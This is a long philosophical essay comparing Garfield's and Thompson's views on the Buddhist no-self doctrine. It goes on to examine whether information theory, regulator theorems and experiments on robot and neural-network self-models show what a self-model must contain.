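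Thompson accepts much of what a Mādhyamika would say about the cell, including that it could not exist without nutrients, water and earlier cells. They disagree about whether the cell's unity also depends on someone's concepts. Some boundaries do seem to depend on concepts. A physiologist studying digestion may count the bacteria in a woman's gut as part of the system, and a geneticist may leave them out. But neither could decide that the woman and her chair are one organism.

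### The minimal self

Some philosophers defend a minimal self, which is the first-person way of having experiences and requires neither a life story nor a concept of oneself. For example, a dentist knows that a patient's tooth hurts from her wince and the X-ray, while the patient knows it by feeling the pain. Dan Zahavi calls this first-person feature of her experience "for-me-ness". According to Thompson, Zahavi claims that nothing without it deserves to be called a self, but he also believes in a narrative self and a social one.

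In *Losing Yourself*, a course text taken from his book *Losing Ourselves*, Garfield (2024) objects that for-me-ness cannot distinguish one person's experiences from another's. Everyone's experiences are "for me" to the person having them, so nobody can compare two people's experiences and find the property in only one set. Thompson replies that Zahavi is comparing two ways in which an experience can be present to one person. A patient's toothache is present to her in one way and her dentist's headache in another. For-me-ness describes how she has the pain, much as "slowly" describes how someone walks, and is not an extra item that she could look for. This answers the objection as Garfield puts it. Zahavi has granted, in *Consciousness, Self-consciousness, Selfhood*, that some of his earlier work was ambiguous.

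Galen Strawson argues that all awareness involves awareness of itself. Someone who sees an apple also experiences seeing it, without having to think "I am seeing an apple". He holds that experience always has a subject, but the subject is nothing more than the experience. It therefore need not last longer than the experience.

Garfield and Thompson disagree about how to interpret a story in the Chinese classic *Zhuangzi*. Butcher Ding is so skilled at carving oxen that he no longer looks as he cuts through the gaps between the joints. Garfield thinks Ding has no sense of being a subject facing an object. Thompson says Strawson could agree and still hold that there is a subject, because the carving feels like something to Ding, who describes it in detail.

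Neither Zahavi nor Strawson claims that a lasting substance has these experiences, so an argument against such a substance does not refute their views. Vasubandhu could accept much of what they say, but he would deny that a pain needs a subject.

Siderits (2021), in *Born Believers?*, doubts that experience has any distinctive first-person feel. He imagines seeing a mango in a market and wanting it because "it reminds me of the first time I ate one". He could report the same thing without "I" by saying that an earlier taste, in the series of mental events associated with this brain and body, left a memory trace, and that the sight of the mango revived the trace and caused a desire. The buyer can use "this" to direct his actions as well as he can use "I". Zahavi could answer that the buyer knows which body is "this" one only because he experiences it from the inside.

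### Persons without selves

Garfield agrees with Thompson that people exist and that biology and society make them what they are. He calls them persons. He uses "self" to mean a single subject and agent that has a body and a mind but is distinct from both, and he thinks no such self exists.

Garfield says a person is more like a role than like the actor who plays it. Shakespeare made Hamlet up, but it is still true that Hamlet is a Dane, whoever plays him. Money is a closer comparison. Banknotes can buy things, but they would lose their value if everyone stopped accepting them. Persons also depend on shared practices, so Garfield calls us "fictional, but also factual".

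In an interview with Tricycle, Jay Garfield applies the chariot argument to the college where he teaches. The college exists, although there is no separate thing that owns its library, lawns and president. In *Losing Yourself*, he uses institutions to answer Indian philosophers who argued that memory requires a lasting self. He argues that a college can remember its past and plan for its future even though no single part of it does all the remembering.

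Garfield also has an answer to Thompson's point about organisms. He told Tricycle that a person's body is part of the actor and that the person is the role. Biology can then set the boundaries of the organism while convention sets those of the person. But a theatre can give the role of Hamlet to another actor, whereas most people would say that Garfield had been replaced if someone else took over his classes, name and dogs. Garfield could reply that our conventions tie each person to one body, but those conventions would then rely on a unity that the organism already has, which is close to what Thompson claims.

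In *Being You — Or Not*, Zahavi (2024) argues that a philosopher who denies the self cannot make sense of a real "you". Garfield thinks the "you" comes first. He cites research by the psychologist Vasudevi Reddy, which he takes to show that infants recognise their caregivers as persons before they recognise themselves. Whether this answers Zahavi depends on whether being a "you" requires more than being a person in Garfield's sense.

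### Usain Bolt's body

Garfield thinks that nearly everyone believes, deep down, in the kind of self he rejects. To show this, he asks readers to think of someone whose body they would like to have for a while. He would like the sprinter Usain Bolt's for 9.6 seconds, to feel what running that fast is like. He wants to be Jay Garfield with Bolt's body, not to be Bolt, since Bolt is already Bolt and Garfield gains nothing from that. He then asks readers to do the same with a mind, and picks Stephen Hawking's, for long enough to understand quantum gravity. He concludes that anyone who can follow this takes herself to be something that has a body and a mind and could exchange both, "just like changing your clothes".

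Thompson considers the argument invalid. Some readers may fail to imagine the swap because they carry over something of their own body or mind. Even if they succeed, imagining something on instruction does not show that they already believed it, since the instructions may have produced the apparent belief. Perhaps people ordinarily experience themselves as agents engaged in the world, and feel like a detached owner only when a philosopher prompts them to. Thompson has used the same thought experiment, but only to illustrate the kind of self that Buddhists deny.

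He is right that the inference fails as a proof. Readers can follow a story about a man who wakes up as an insect, but this does not show that they think they might be insects. The ease of the exercise could still be weak evidence for Garfield's theory if it explains that ease better than other theories do.

Garfield's remarks to Tricycle bring his view closer to Thompson's. He says that people do not think of themselves as selves all the time. They start to when something makes them think about who they are, and they forget it when they are absorbed in music, sport or conversation. Thompson could agree that the question of who they are prompts people to think of themselves as selves. The two still disagree about whether the question brings out a belief that people already had.

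### How much of the dispute is about a word

Garfield (2022) argues that even if neuroscientists found a centre in the brain that coordinated everything a person does, it would not be a self, because it would be internally complex and constantly changing. Thompson defines a self as a process, so he could not reject the centre for those reasons. The two could agree on every fact about the centre and disagree only about whether to call it a self.

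Thompson defends his usage by pointing out that phenomenologists and many cognitive scientists do not use "self" for a separate owner. Jonardon Ganeri finds that early Buddhist texts reject a self that acts as an inner chief executive. He agrees with them but defends a different kind of self, one that consists in owning one's experiences and commitments.

Garfield insists that his disagreement with Thompson is "not merely verbal". He compares Thompson to the Personalists, who also held that something real arises in dependence on the aggregates. He objects that Thompson's "I" is produced by a single organism, whereas people owe their identities to public roles such as teacher, father or friend. Thompson includes social relations in the making of a self, however, which weakens this objection. Garfield also objects that experience and decision-making are too fragmented for there to be one subject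 or agent, and that a person has "no center, no unity, no persistence". This is partly a factual claim, and research on how far a brain integrates its decisions is relevant to it.

They also disagree about Candrakīrti. Thompson reads him as accepting a self that depends on causes and on naming. Garfield quotes a later verse that says there is no such entity. He admits that even if he has read Candrakīrti correctly, Thompson might still be right about the self.

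### What people take themselves to be

Garfield restricts the word "self" to a separate owner because he thinks people instinctively see themselves that way. Thompson says that to establish this psychological claim, Garfield would need an independently tested theory of people's habitual sense of self that predicts they would find the Bolt story easy to imagine.

To test such a theory, psychologists would need to know how people think of themselves when nobody has suggested a swap. They could interrupt people at random moments and ask what they had just been aware of. Frequent mentions of an owner behind body and mind would support Garfield, while reports of simply reaching, walking or worrying would support Thompson. The question might itself make people look for an owner, so the researchers would also need indirect measures. They could tell the Bolt story to people who grew up without stories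 about souls, or test whether a rival script is just as easy to follow. Bernard Williams gave a reason to think it might be. He described one exchange of memories and character in two ways. In the first, people seem to go wherever their memories go. In the second, a man learns that someone will wipe his memories tomorrow and then torture him, and he still seems to have every reason to be afraid.

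Evidence from child development can help show whether belief in a separate self is instinctive. Siderits accepts that newborns are predisposed to look at smiling faces and that infants are good at following another person's gaze. But he cites the view that children learn to explain other people's behaviour by their mental states, typically from about the age of four, and only then explain their own behaviour in the same way. He infers that cultures probably teach the sense of being an "I", and that it spread because it helped those cultures succeed. Reddy's findings also suggest that awareness of other people comes before awareness of oneself. This fits Garfield's account of persons but makes it harder to call that belief instinctive, although a learned belief can still be universal and hard to lose.

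Siderits also asks whether belief in a self, if it is a mistake, is more like a visual illusion or a wrong judgement. Two lines of equal length can still look unequal after someone measures them, whereas a passenger who thinks the train opposite is leaving stops seeing it move once she feels her own train pulling out. He thinks belief in a self is a wrong judgement that comes from the habit of using "I" for many connected events. He grants that arguments alone do not remove the sense of being an "I", and Abhidharma texts prescribe meditation for faults that understanding cannot cure. The persistence of this sense would support Garfield only if what persists includes the sense of a separate owner. If it is only the feeling of being a living body that acts, Thompson already counts that as part of the self.

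## Whether prediction and control determine what a self-model contains

Garfield and Thompson disagree about whether people's sense of self includes a separate owner. Self-model theorists explain whatever it includes by saying that the brain keeps what helps it predict and control, and drops the rest. If they are right, an organism's tasks determine what its self-model contains, and a constructed self could be far from arbitrary. How much the tasks determine is partly a mathematical question.

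### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) argue in *The information bottleneck method* that nobody can define a good summary of a signal without first choosing what it should preserve. They use the example of compressing a voice recording. A transcript takes up far less space than the sound and keeps every word, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know who was speaking.

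Their method starts with a state X and with Y, the thing that a summary of X has to predict. It then looks for the summary T that makes this quantity as small as possible:

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The letter I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty that the toss of a fair coin resolves. I(X;T) measures how much detail about the state the summary keeps, which should be low, and I(T;Y) measures how much the summary reveals about Y, which should be high. The number β sets how many bits of detail are worth keeping to gain one bit of prediction. When β is zero, the best summary gives every state the same label. As β grows, the best summary becomes more detailed. *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) notes that the number of labels also sets a limit. With two labels,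 a summary can keep at most one bit about the state.

### A reader in a café

Suppose a woman is reading in a café, and her brain has one bit to summarise the state of her attention. Her attention is on the page (A) or on the people nearby (B), and she is alert (1) or drowsy (2). The four combinations are equally likely. The table below gives her chance of success at two tasks, following the page and catching her cup if somebody knocks it off the table.

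| State | Attention and alertness | Follows the page | Catches the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | on the page, alert | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A2 | on the page, drowsy | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| B1 | on the next table, alert | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| B2 | on the next table, drowsy | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Suppose she only wants to follow the page. Without information about her state, success and failure are equally likely, so there is one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the exact state removes 0.552 bits on average. A summary that records only the letter predicts success with probability 0.90 for A and 0.10 for B. It keeps 0.531 bits, about 96% of what the exact state provides, although its predicted probability is slightly wrong for every state. A summary that records only the number predicts success with probability 0.55 for one number and 0.45 for the other, and keeps 0.007 bits.

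Recording the letter takes one bit and recording the exact state takes two, but the extra bit adds only 0.021 bits of predictive information. Of the three options of recording nothing, the letter or the exact state, the letter is best when β is between about 1.9 and 48. The method also allows summaries that assign labels partly at random, which can do better at some values of β. So a brain can have good reason to record only the letter even if it has room for the exact state.

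If she wants to catch the cup, the alert states have the high probabilities. The number then keeps 96% of the useful information, and the letter keeps almost none. Her attention hasn't changed, and both summaries are equally short.

A goal and a world together therefore determine much of what a summary contains, which compression alone does not, because they make one of these summaries nearly as good as the full description and the other nearly worthless. The world matters as much as the goal. If a stronger drug made it impossible to read while drowsy, her brain would need to record her alertness when the goal was reading, too. Dharmakīrti reached a similar conclusion about concepts when he compared the ascetic with the dog.

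A living organism also has less freedom over its goals than an engineer, since it must keep its temperature and blood sugar within limits or die. But these limits don't fully determine what its self-model contains. Tishby and colleagues assume the probabilities connecting X and Y are already known, whereas a brain has to learn them from limited experience. Their method also determines only which states share a label. Graziano thinks the brain depicts attention as a non-physical grasp of things, but a brain that depicted it as a competition among signals could sort its states the same way and predict equally well. So the need to predict can explain why a brain keeps track of attention, but not why people describe it as they do.

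### Why no finite system can model itself completely

A map of the London Underground on a platform wall is part of the station. If the map showed everything in the station, it would have to show itself, with a smaller map on it, and so on without end.

Counting leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a machine has ten switches and uses three of them to record its own state. Three switches have 8 possible settings and ten have 1,024, so each setting of the record has to stand for 128 states of the machine on average. The record can be complete only if the positions of the other seven switches can always be worked out from those three.

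A system can still contain a complete description of its own design. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a finite string of symbols can't contain an exact copy of itself as one of its parts, but a system can store a compressed description of itself and have another part expand it. Programmers use this method to write programs that print their own full text. Such a description covers what stays fixed about the system but not everything the system is doing at each moment.

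Unlimited memory alone would not solve the problem. AIXI, an idealised agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, considers every environment that a computer program could generate. But no program can compute AIXI, so AIXI does not consider worlds that contain itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a reflective oracle, a mathematical device, unavailable to brains, that lets such agents make consistent predictions about worlds containing themselves and one another.

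Every running self-model in a complicated finite system therefore leaves something out, but this does not make it wrong. In the café, the label A is exactly right if it means that the woman is in one of two states whose average chance of following the page is 90%, but wrong if it means that her actual chance is exactly 90%. A system makes an error when it treats the summary as the full truth, and Metzinger's theory of transparency is meant to explain why people do this. The limit on self-models does even less to explain belief in an unchanging owner, because that belief adds something to the facts instead of leaving something out.

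### What a good regulator needs

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If the title were true, anything that controlled itself well would have to be a model of itself.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that Conant and Ashby's proof shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each situation in one fixed way. Conant and Ashby count this rule as a model, but the rule may prescribe the same response to everything. If closing a window keeps a bedroom quiet whatever is happening in the street, the best regulator keeps it closed, and an observer can learn nothing about the street from the window's position. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo,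 Biehl and colleagues, 2025) adds that the theorem applies only to regulators that are not unnecessarily complex.

Control engineers have a more rigorous result, the internal model principle. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) analyse a version in which a controller must cope with a disturbance it cannot influence, as a harbour gate does with the tide. The controller must eventually reach its target and stay there from any starting state. Given some further assumptions, one of which they find difficult to motivate, the controller's states then change in step with the disturbance. In the harbour example, each state of the controller corresponds to many states of the sea. The controller therefore has a model in a clear sense, but it is a model of the tide rather than of the controller itself.

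*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) measures control by compression. It counts a regulator as good if the record of what happens has a shorter description when the regulator is on than when it is off. A heated room, for example, has a steadier temperature record than an unheated one. Ruffini proves that the greater this difference in length, the less likely the regulator and the world are to share little information. The proof assumes that simpler programs are more probable to begin with. Shared information is also a low standard for having a model, since a key shares information with its lock, but few people would call the key a model of the lock.

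Virgo and colleagues ask when an observer can interpret a system as having beliefs. Suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. The room warms by one degree a minute with the heater on and cools at the same rate with it off. The thermostat turns the heater on when the temperature falls to 20 and off when it rises to 24. Once this cycle is running, the room is always between 21 and 24 degrees when the heater is off and between 20 and 23 when it is on. An observer can treat these ranges as the thermostat's "beliefs" about the temperature in each state.

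The beliefs also change sensibly. With the heater off, the thermostat believes that the room is between 21 and 24 degrees, so it should expect 20 to 23 a minute later. If the sensor then reads 20, the thermostat turns the heater on and its belief becomes "between 20 and 23". This is vaguer than the reading but consistent with it, which is allowed because the definition lets an agent forget details. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always find such an interpretation if the agent and its environment never leave some set of acceptable situations once they are in it. Their proof covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps.

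The theorem is general enough to apply even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief attributed to it never changes, and Virgo and colleagues doubt that anyone should take that belief seriously. The interpretation is quite informative for a detective who rules out suspects as clues come in, because the detective's beliefs depend on what happens. The observer still has to decide where the agent ends, what it is trying to do and how it does it. Observers may disagree about these choices, but the patterns that make an interpretation possible belong to the system itself.

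### Agents that can achieve many goals

Richens and colleagues start with an agent that is competent at many goals. For example, an experimenter might ask an agent to press a lever a hundred times, where each press has a 30% chance of delivering food. The agent must choose beforehand whether success means getting food at most r times or more than r times. A competent agent chooses "more than" when r is 5 and "at most" when r is 60. The experimenter raises r step by step and finds that the agent switches at about 30. The experimenter can therefore estimate how often the lever works from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent.

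The general proof uses goals like these. It assumes a world with finitely many states, in which every state is reachable from every other and the probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state and has at least two actions to choose from. It must also be able to achieve goals with up to n steps, with a success rate no more than a fraction δ below that of the best possible agent. Someone who knows the agent's choices can then estimate the probability p that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

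√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if p is 0.3, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the true value. If the agent can handle goals of 1,001 steps, the estimate is within about 0.02.

Agents that care only about the next step do not need such a model. An agent choosing between two levers needs to know only which one is better, not how often either works. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an optimal agent of this kind may reveal nothing about these probabilities.

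They also tested the method on agents in a random artificial world with 20 states and five actions. Although the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the assumption about competence, the average error of the recovered models fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their world and sometimes act at random, and shows that competence at a smaller set of goals is enough.

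This result is much stronger than Conant and Ashby's, but "contain" here means that someone could work out the probabilities from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem does not show that the agent uses a model to plan. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, set a stricter standard. A simple function must be able to read the model off the network's internal activity, and no equally simple function may be able to read it off the input. They note that a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table, and they do not think it helpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Metzinger needs a model in something like this stricter sense, because he claims that the self-model is a structure in the brain.

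### Does any of this require a model of oneself?

All these theorems are about the environment, even when an agent regulates its own body. Virgo and colleagues infer that a system that regulates itself well must model its surroundings, which is nearly the opposite of what a self-model theorist would want to prove.

A self-model theorist can reply that the agent is the brain, and the body is part of its environment. The length of an arm then affects what happens when the brain sends a command, so a brain that can achieve many goals with that arm must encode something about its length. This supports Hohwy and Michael's claim that a brain models its body for the same reason that it models the seasons. But the reply does not explain how the brain connects this body with the movements it can directly guide, a connection Perry had to make when he realised that the leaking sugar was his.

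A model of the body also differs from a model of what one will do with it. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) separate three tasks: predicting what one will observe given one's actions, predicting how one will act given one's observations, and predicting the whole course of events. Each task has its own smallest adequate model, and a model sufficient for one may not be sufficient for another. The probabilities that Richens and colleagues recover belong to the first task, because they describe what happens if the agent presses the lever, not whether the agent will press it.

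Baltieri and colleagues give an example in which knowing an agent's habits makes the world much easier to model. A coin lies under a frosted glass. Each turn, a man either shakes the glass, which tosses the coin again, or leaves it alone, and then gets a blurred look at the coin. If he might leave it alone for any number of turns, a model of the coin must allow for infinitely many degrees of confidence, because each look adds evidence. But if he always shakes the glass again after leaving it alone once or twice, a model of the man and the coin together needs only five states in their version of this case. This resembles the finding that some neural networks become simpler when they learn to model themselves. But an observer could hold the five-state model just as well as the man, who needs only to follow his habit.

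Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, argues informally that anyone who wants to predict events has to predict their own responses too. An agent that always carries out its plans can do this just by looking at the plan. But a woman who buys a tub of ice cream for Sunday may eat it tonight, so to decide whether to buy it, she has to predict her later choices. The argument therefore works best for agents that, like people, cannot simply settle in advance what they will do.

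Other people give an agent a further reason to model itself. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. If others are trying to predict what an agent will do, it can understand them better by modelling what they expect of it. In one case, two identical copies of an agent play a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent that models only its environment treats its own choice as separate from its twin's, and betrays. An agent that models itself as part of the world expects its twin to reach the same decision, so it cooperates, and both end up better off.

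Some decision theorists reject the second agent's reasoning because its choice does not cause its twin to cooperate. They would still have to accept that an agent can use its knowledge of itself to predict others who resemble it. This fits Hohwy and Michael's suggestion that children learn to model themselves partly through other people. But only agents that live among others like themselves have this reason to model themselves, and the model they need for it is a forecast of their own behaviour that doesn't include an owner of experience.

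### Would different modellers agree?

Even if most agents need some kind of self-model, they could divide themselves up in different ways. Dennett discussed a general form of this problem in "Real Patterns" (1991). Suppose a page of black and white dots shows a row of vertical bars, with a tenth of the dots flipped at random. Someone could copy the page dot by dot, or just write "bars, with a tenth of the dots wrong". For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than the dot-by-dot copy. Two people may find different patterns on the same page, each with its own rate of error, and both may predict hidden dots better than chance. He thinks there need not be a further fact about which of them is right.

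The letter and the number in the café are both real patterns in this sense, and so are the traits a biographer finds in someone's life and the habits an insurance company finds in it. Selves are therefore more than inventions, but this doesn't settle how many equally good descriptions one person can have.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one modeller can be sure that another's concepts will translate into their own. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about a thousand rolls of a loaded die. Alice explains the rolls by the die's bias, a hidden variable, or "latent". If she splits the rolls into two batches of 500, the bias meets two conditions, at least approximately. Once she knows the bias, the first batch doesn't help her predict the second, and she can estimate the bias from either batch alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both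 conditions a natural latent.

Bob may think about the die quite differently, perhaps in terms of a lead weight near one of its faces. But his variable has to account for everything the two batches have in common. That includes the bias, since it can be worked out from either batch, so the bias must follow from Bob's variable too. Bob's variable may contain more than Alice's, such as who put the weight there. Conversely, Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable meets the first condition but not the second, it isn't guaranteed to follow from Bob's, because Bob could use as his explanation a batch from which her variable can't be worked out.

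This suggests that modellers of a person will agree about some things more than others. Almost any hour of reaching reveals the length of an arm, so a brain, a tailor and a robot engineer should probably all have some variable from which it can be worked out. They are less likely to agree about shyness, because a single year may not reveal how shy someone is. A woman may seem much shyer in a year among strangers than in a year among old friends. A modeller could then explain what the two years have in common by her job, her marriage and a quarrel with her sister, and have no variable from which her shyness can be worked out. Wentworth and Lorell accept that natural latents do not always exist.

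The felt owner of experience is a harder case. Alice and Bob could agree on every prediction about the woman, and their variables could translate perfectly into each other, even if Alice thinks hers describe an unchanging soul and Bob thinks his describe a brain. Their agreement would show that both had found a real pattern, but not that a soul explained it.

### When goals differ

The guarantee assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the same observations, but modellers with different goals may not try to. In the café, a friend who wants to discuss the book needs the letter, while a waiter worried about the cup needs the number. Neither can work out the other's summary from their own. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) connects this to older philosophical arguments about translation. People who start from the same observations may be estimating different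 things, so only part of what one represents carries over to the other.

Models are more likely to agree when they serve many goals. Anyone who wants both to follow the page and to catch the cup needs both the letter and the number. Richens and colleagues' theorem similarly implies that agents competent at enough goals in the same world must all encode roughly the same probabilities. A human body serves many purposes, so a brain should have less freedom in how it models that body than a thermostat has in how it models a room. But brains have limited resources and must simplify whatever matters least to them. A creature with other needs would simplify different things, as a mosquito does in treating a person mainly as a source of warmth and carbon dioxide.

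Wentworth and Lorell point out that people learn words from a handful of examples, and that separately trained neural networks often develop similar internal representations. This is evidence that minds converge, but it is weak evidence about selves, because people have similar bodies and needs, and many neural networks learn from text in which people talk about themselves.

A better test would compare self-models that developed independently. Researchers could train many robots without any human language, giving some arms, others wheels, and others parts spread across a room. They could also vary the robots' goals and place only some robots among others that try to predict them. They could then look inside each robot for a self-model that meets Li and colleagues' standard, and check whether altering it changed what the robot did. Finally, they could test whether the variables in one robot's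 self-model predicted those in another's.

If robots with the same body but different goals modelled themselves in much the same way, that would mean the body and the world mostly determine what a self-model contains. If their models changed with their goals, self-models would be non-arbitrary only relative to a goal. The strongest claim, that every adequate model contains a single self, would gain support only if a variable representing a single self also appeared in the models of the scattered robots and of those that operated alone. Researchers would also have to vary the learning method, because machines with similar designs might form similar models for that reason alone.

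## Experiments on what self-models do and where they err

Comparing the self-models of many differently built robots would be a large project, but smaller experiments can already test two parts of the self-model theorists' explanation. If brains keep self-models because they help with prediction and control, a system with a self-model should do better at these than a similar system without one. And if self-models are wrong because they are simplified, their errors should be the kind that simplifying produces, such as treating two different states as the same.

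### Robots that learn their own bodies

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that started without a description of how its parts fitted together. It made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated several models of its body that could explain the tilt. It then chose a next movement for which these models predicted different results. Once it had a good model, it used that model to work out a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found a different gait. Lipson's group later built an arm that learned from camera images which points in space its body would occupy, and in 2025 described robots that learned such models from a single ordinary camera.

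A model of the body clearly helps these robots, especially after damage, when movements that used to work no longer do. Graziano and Webb note similar evidence in humans, who have trouble moving an arm accurately or even holding it still when it is numb and out of sight. But the robots' models cover only shape and movement. They contain no owner or decider, so they can't show why people believe in one.

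Kahl, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self*, modelled something closer to the feeling of agency. Their simulated agent tracks how well its predictions about its own actions come true, both for single movements and for its overall strategy. This "sense of control" affects how much new evidence changes the agent's next predictions. In their simulations, the best balance between the two levels depended on how predictable the situation was, and the sense of control helped the agent find it. This self-model is very compressed, since it records how well the agent's predictions are holding up but not why. Kahl and colleagues do not claim that it explains what being in control feels like.

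### Keeping track of attention

In 2021 Andrew Wilterson and Graziano tested attention schema theory's prediction that a model of attention helps an agent control its attention. Their artificial agent had to move a spotlight of visual attention. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) describes the result as a clear advantage for the agent with the model.

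However, the researchers had built in the model, which gave the agent the exact position of its attentional spotlight. The experiment therefore could not show whether an agent would develop such a model by itself. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, gave an agent spare capacity that it could use for anything while it learned to catch a ball in a noisy scene. The harder it was to determine where the agent's attention was, the more of this capacity the agent used to track it. The agent stored only partial information about the spotlight's position. This is good evidence that need affects what a self-model contains, at least in a simple agent with one task.

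Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, tried a more compressed model in transformers, a common type of neural network. A transformer computes attention scores, which set how much each part of the input affects the processing of the others. The researchers added a component that matches these scores to a limited set of learned codes, rebuilds an approximate version from the codes, and adds it to the original scores. They report that the network classified images more accurately, learned faster and handled noisy images better. The codes could help because they describe the network's attention, or because compressing any signal into a few codes removes some noise. Testing a version that compresses another part of the network by the same amount would help to separate these explanations.

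### Networks that read each other's attention

Graziano also thinks that a model of one's own attention helps with understanding other people's. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) trained transformers to sort photographs into two kinds, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Some transformers also had to predict their own attention scores, a task that made up 5% of their training objective. They recorded the attention scores of one network, the sender, and made a shuffled copy of each record. They then trained the last part of a second network, the receiver, to tell real records from shuffled ones, a task on which guessing would give 50% accuracy.

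| | Receiver with an attention schema | Receiver without one |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with an attention schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without one | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Each figure is an average of 27 results. The schema helped receivers, but it made a much bigger difference in senders. The effect size (partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.57 for the sender's schema and 0.09 for the receiver's. Farrell and colleagues infer that when a network learns to predict its own attention, it also makes that attention more regular and so easier for others to read.

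The sender's effect may have another explanation. Only the networks with a schema had a mechanism that set some attention scores to zero, and the receivers saw the scores after this step. Shuffling may be easier to notice in a pattern with many zeros. To rule this out, the researchers would need to test senders that have the mechanism but do not predict themselves.

The schema made no significant difference to sorting photographs, either at first or after retraining on a new pair of categories. Farrell and colleagues take this as evidence that the schema's benefits are specific to tasks about attention and do not come from having a more complicated network. Saxena and colleagues got better results on images with a different design, so both findings can be right.

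In a further experiment, pairs of networks coloured in a picture together, neither knowing what the other was about to choose. They earned points for each new pixel and lost points when both chose the same pixel. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average reward of 2.04, mixed pairs 1.91, and pairs without schemas 1.76. Farrell and colleagues adapted the design from *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023), which had reported a similar advantage in preliminary tests of cooperating agents.

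In the mixed pairs, the network with the schema coloured few pixels, while its partner coloured more and more. Farrell and colleagues think the partner had learned to predict it. But a network that colours few pixels is easy to avoid even without predicting it, so the reward alone doesn't show which network could predict the other.

### Becoming easier to predict

In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) studied how self-prediction changes a network. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, classify small colour photographs, or judge whether film reviews were positive. Some networks also had to predict the activity of their own inner layers. The researchers then removed the outputs that made these predictions and compared the remaining networks with ones trained without self-prediction.

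They measured complexity by the spread of the connection strengths in the final layer and by an estimate of how many independent adjustments the network effectively uses. A narrower spread means that more connections are close to zero and have little effect. Both measures fell in all three tasks when networks predicted themselves, and the estimate usually fell further when self-prediction counted for more. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or dropped slightly, though it rose a little on the film reviews. When self-prediction counted for too much, the smallest digit networks failed to learn their main task.

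A simplified example shows why this happens. Suppose the activity of one unit in a network varies between 0 and 10, and the network's self-model always predicts 5. The prediction can be off by as much as 5. Training could make the self-model follow the unit's activity. It could also keep the unit's activity between 4 and 6, so that the old prediction is never off by more than 1. Both changes reduce the self-modelling penalty, which depends only on the gap between prediction and activity. The main task limits the second change, since a unit that always stayed at 5 would carry no information about the digit.

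A self-model can therefore become more accurate by changing the system it describes. This makes it partly self-fulfilling, as Hohwy and Michael suggested of children who adjust their behaviour to fit their picture of themselves. A man who decides he is punctual may start leaving home earlier, making the belief true. He might instead have come to think of himself as easygoing and made that true, so the accuracy of his self-model is weaker evidence that the facts determined what it contains.

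It is less clear that self-prediction is special in this respect. Premakumar and colleagues compared their self-predicting networks only with networks that had no extra task, and other extra tasks can also change what a network learns. *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella, 2026) derives how much an extra task of any kind helps a network with new examples, which depends on how the tasks are related and how noisy their training labels are. A fairer comparison would give some networks an equally large prediction task about something they could not make simpler by changing themselves, such as another network's activity.

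Predicting oneself does not always help. In *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025), agents that learned by trial and error also predicted their own next internal state. Making these predictions was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others.

These experiments also provide little evidence about errors of simplification. In the digit networks, the final layer received the same activity that it had to predict, so it could have succeeded by copying that activity without leaving anything out.

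### Seeing a cue and using it

Graziano and Webb predict that attention is harder to control without awareness, and psychologists have also tested this in people. In a 1997 experiment by Peter McCormick, a cue appeared on one side of a screen and the target usually followed on the other. When people noticed the cue, they shifted their attention to the opposite side. When they did not notice it, their attention was drawn to the cue's side, and they responded faster to targets that appeared there.

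In a related 2020 study by Wilterson, Graziano and colleagues, participants did not know that a cue carried information about where a target would appear. When they could see the cue, they learned to use it without realising it. When they could not see it, the cue drew their attention but they did not learn to use it. In a later brain-scanning study, the right temporoparietal junction showed measurable activity when the cue was visible, but not when it was unseen.

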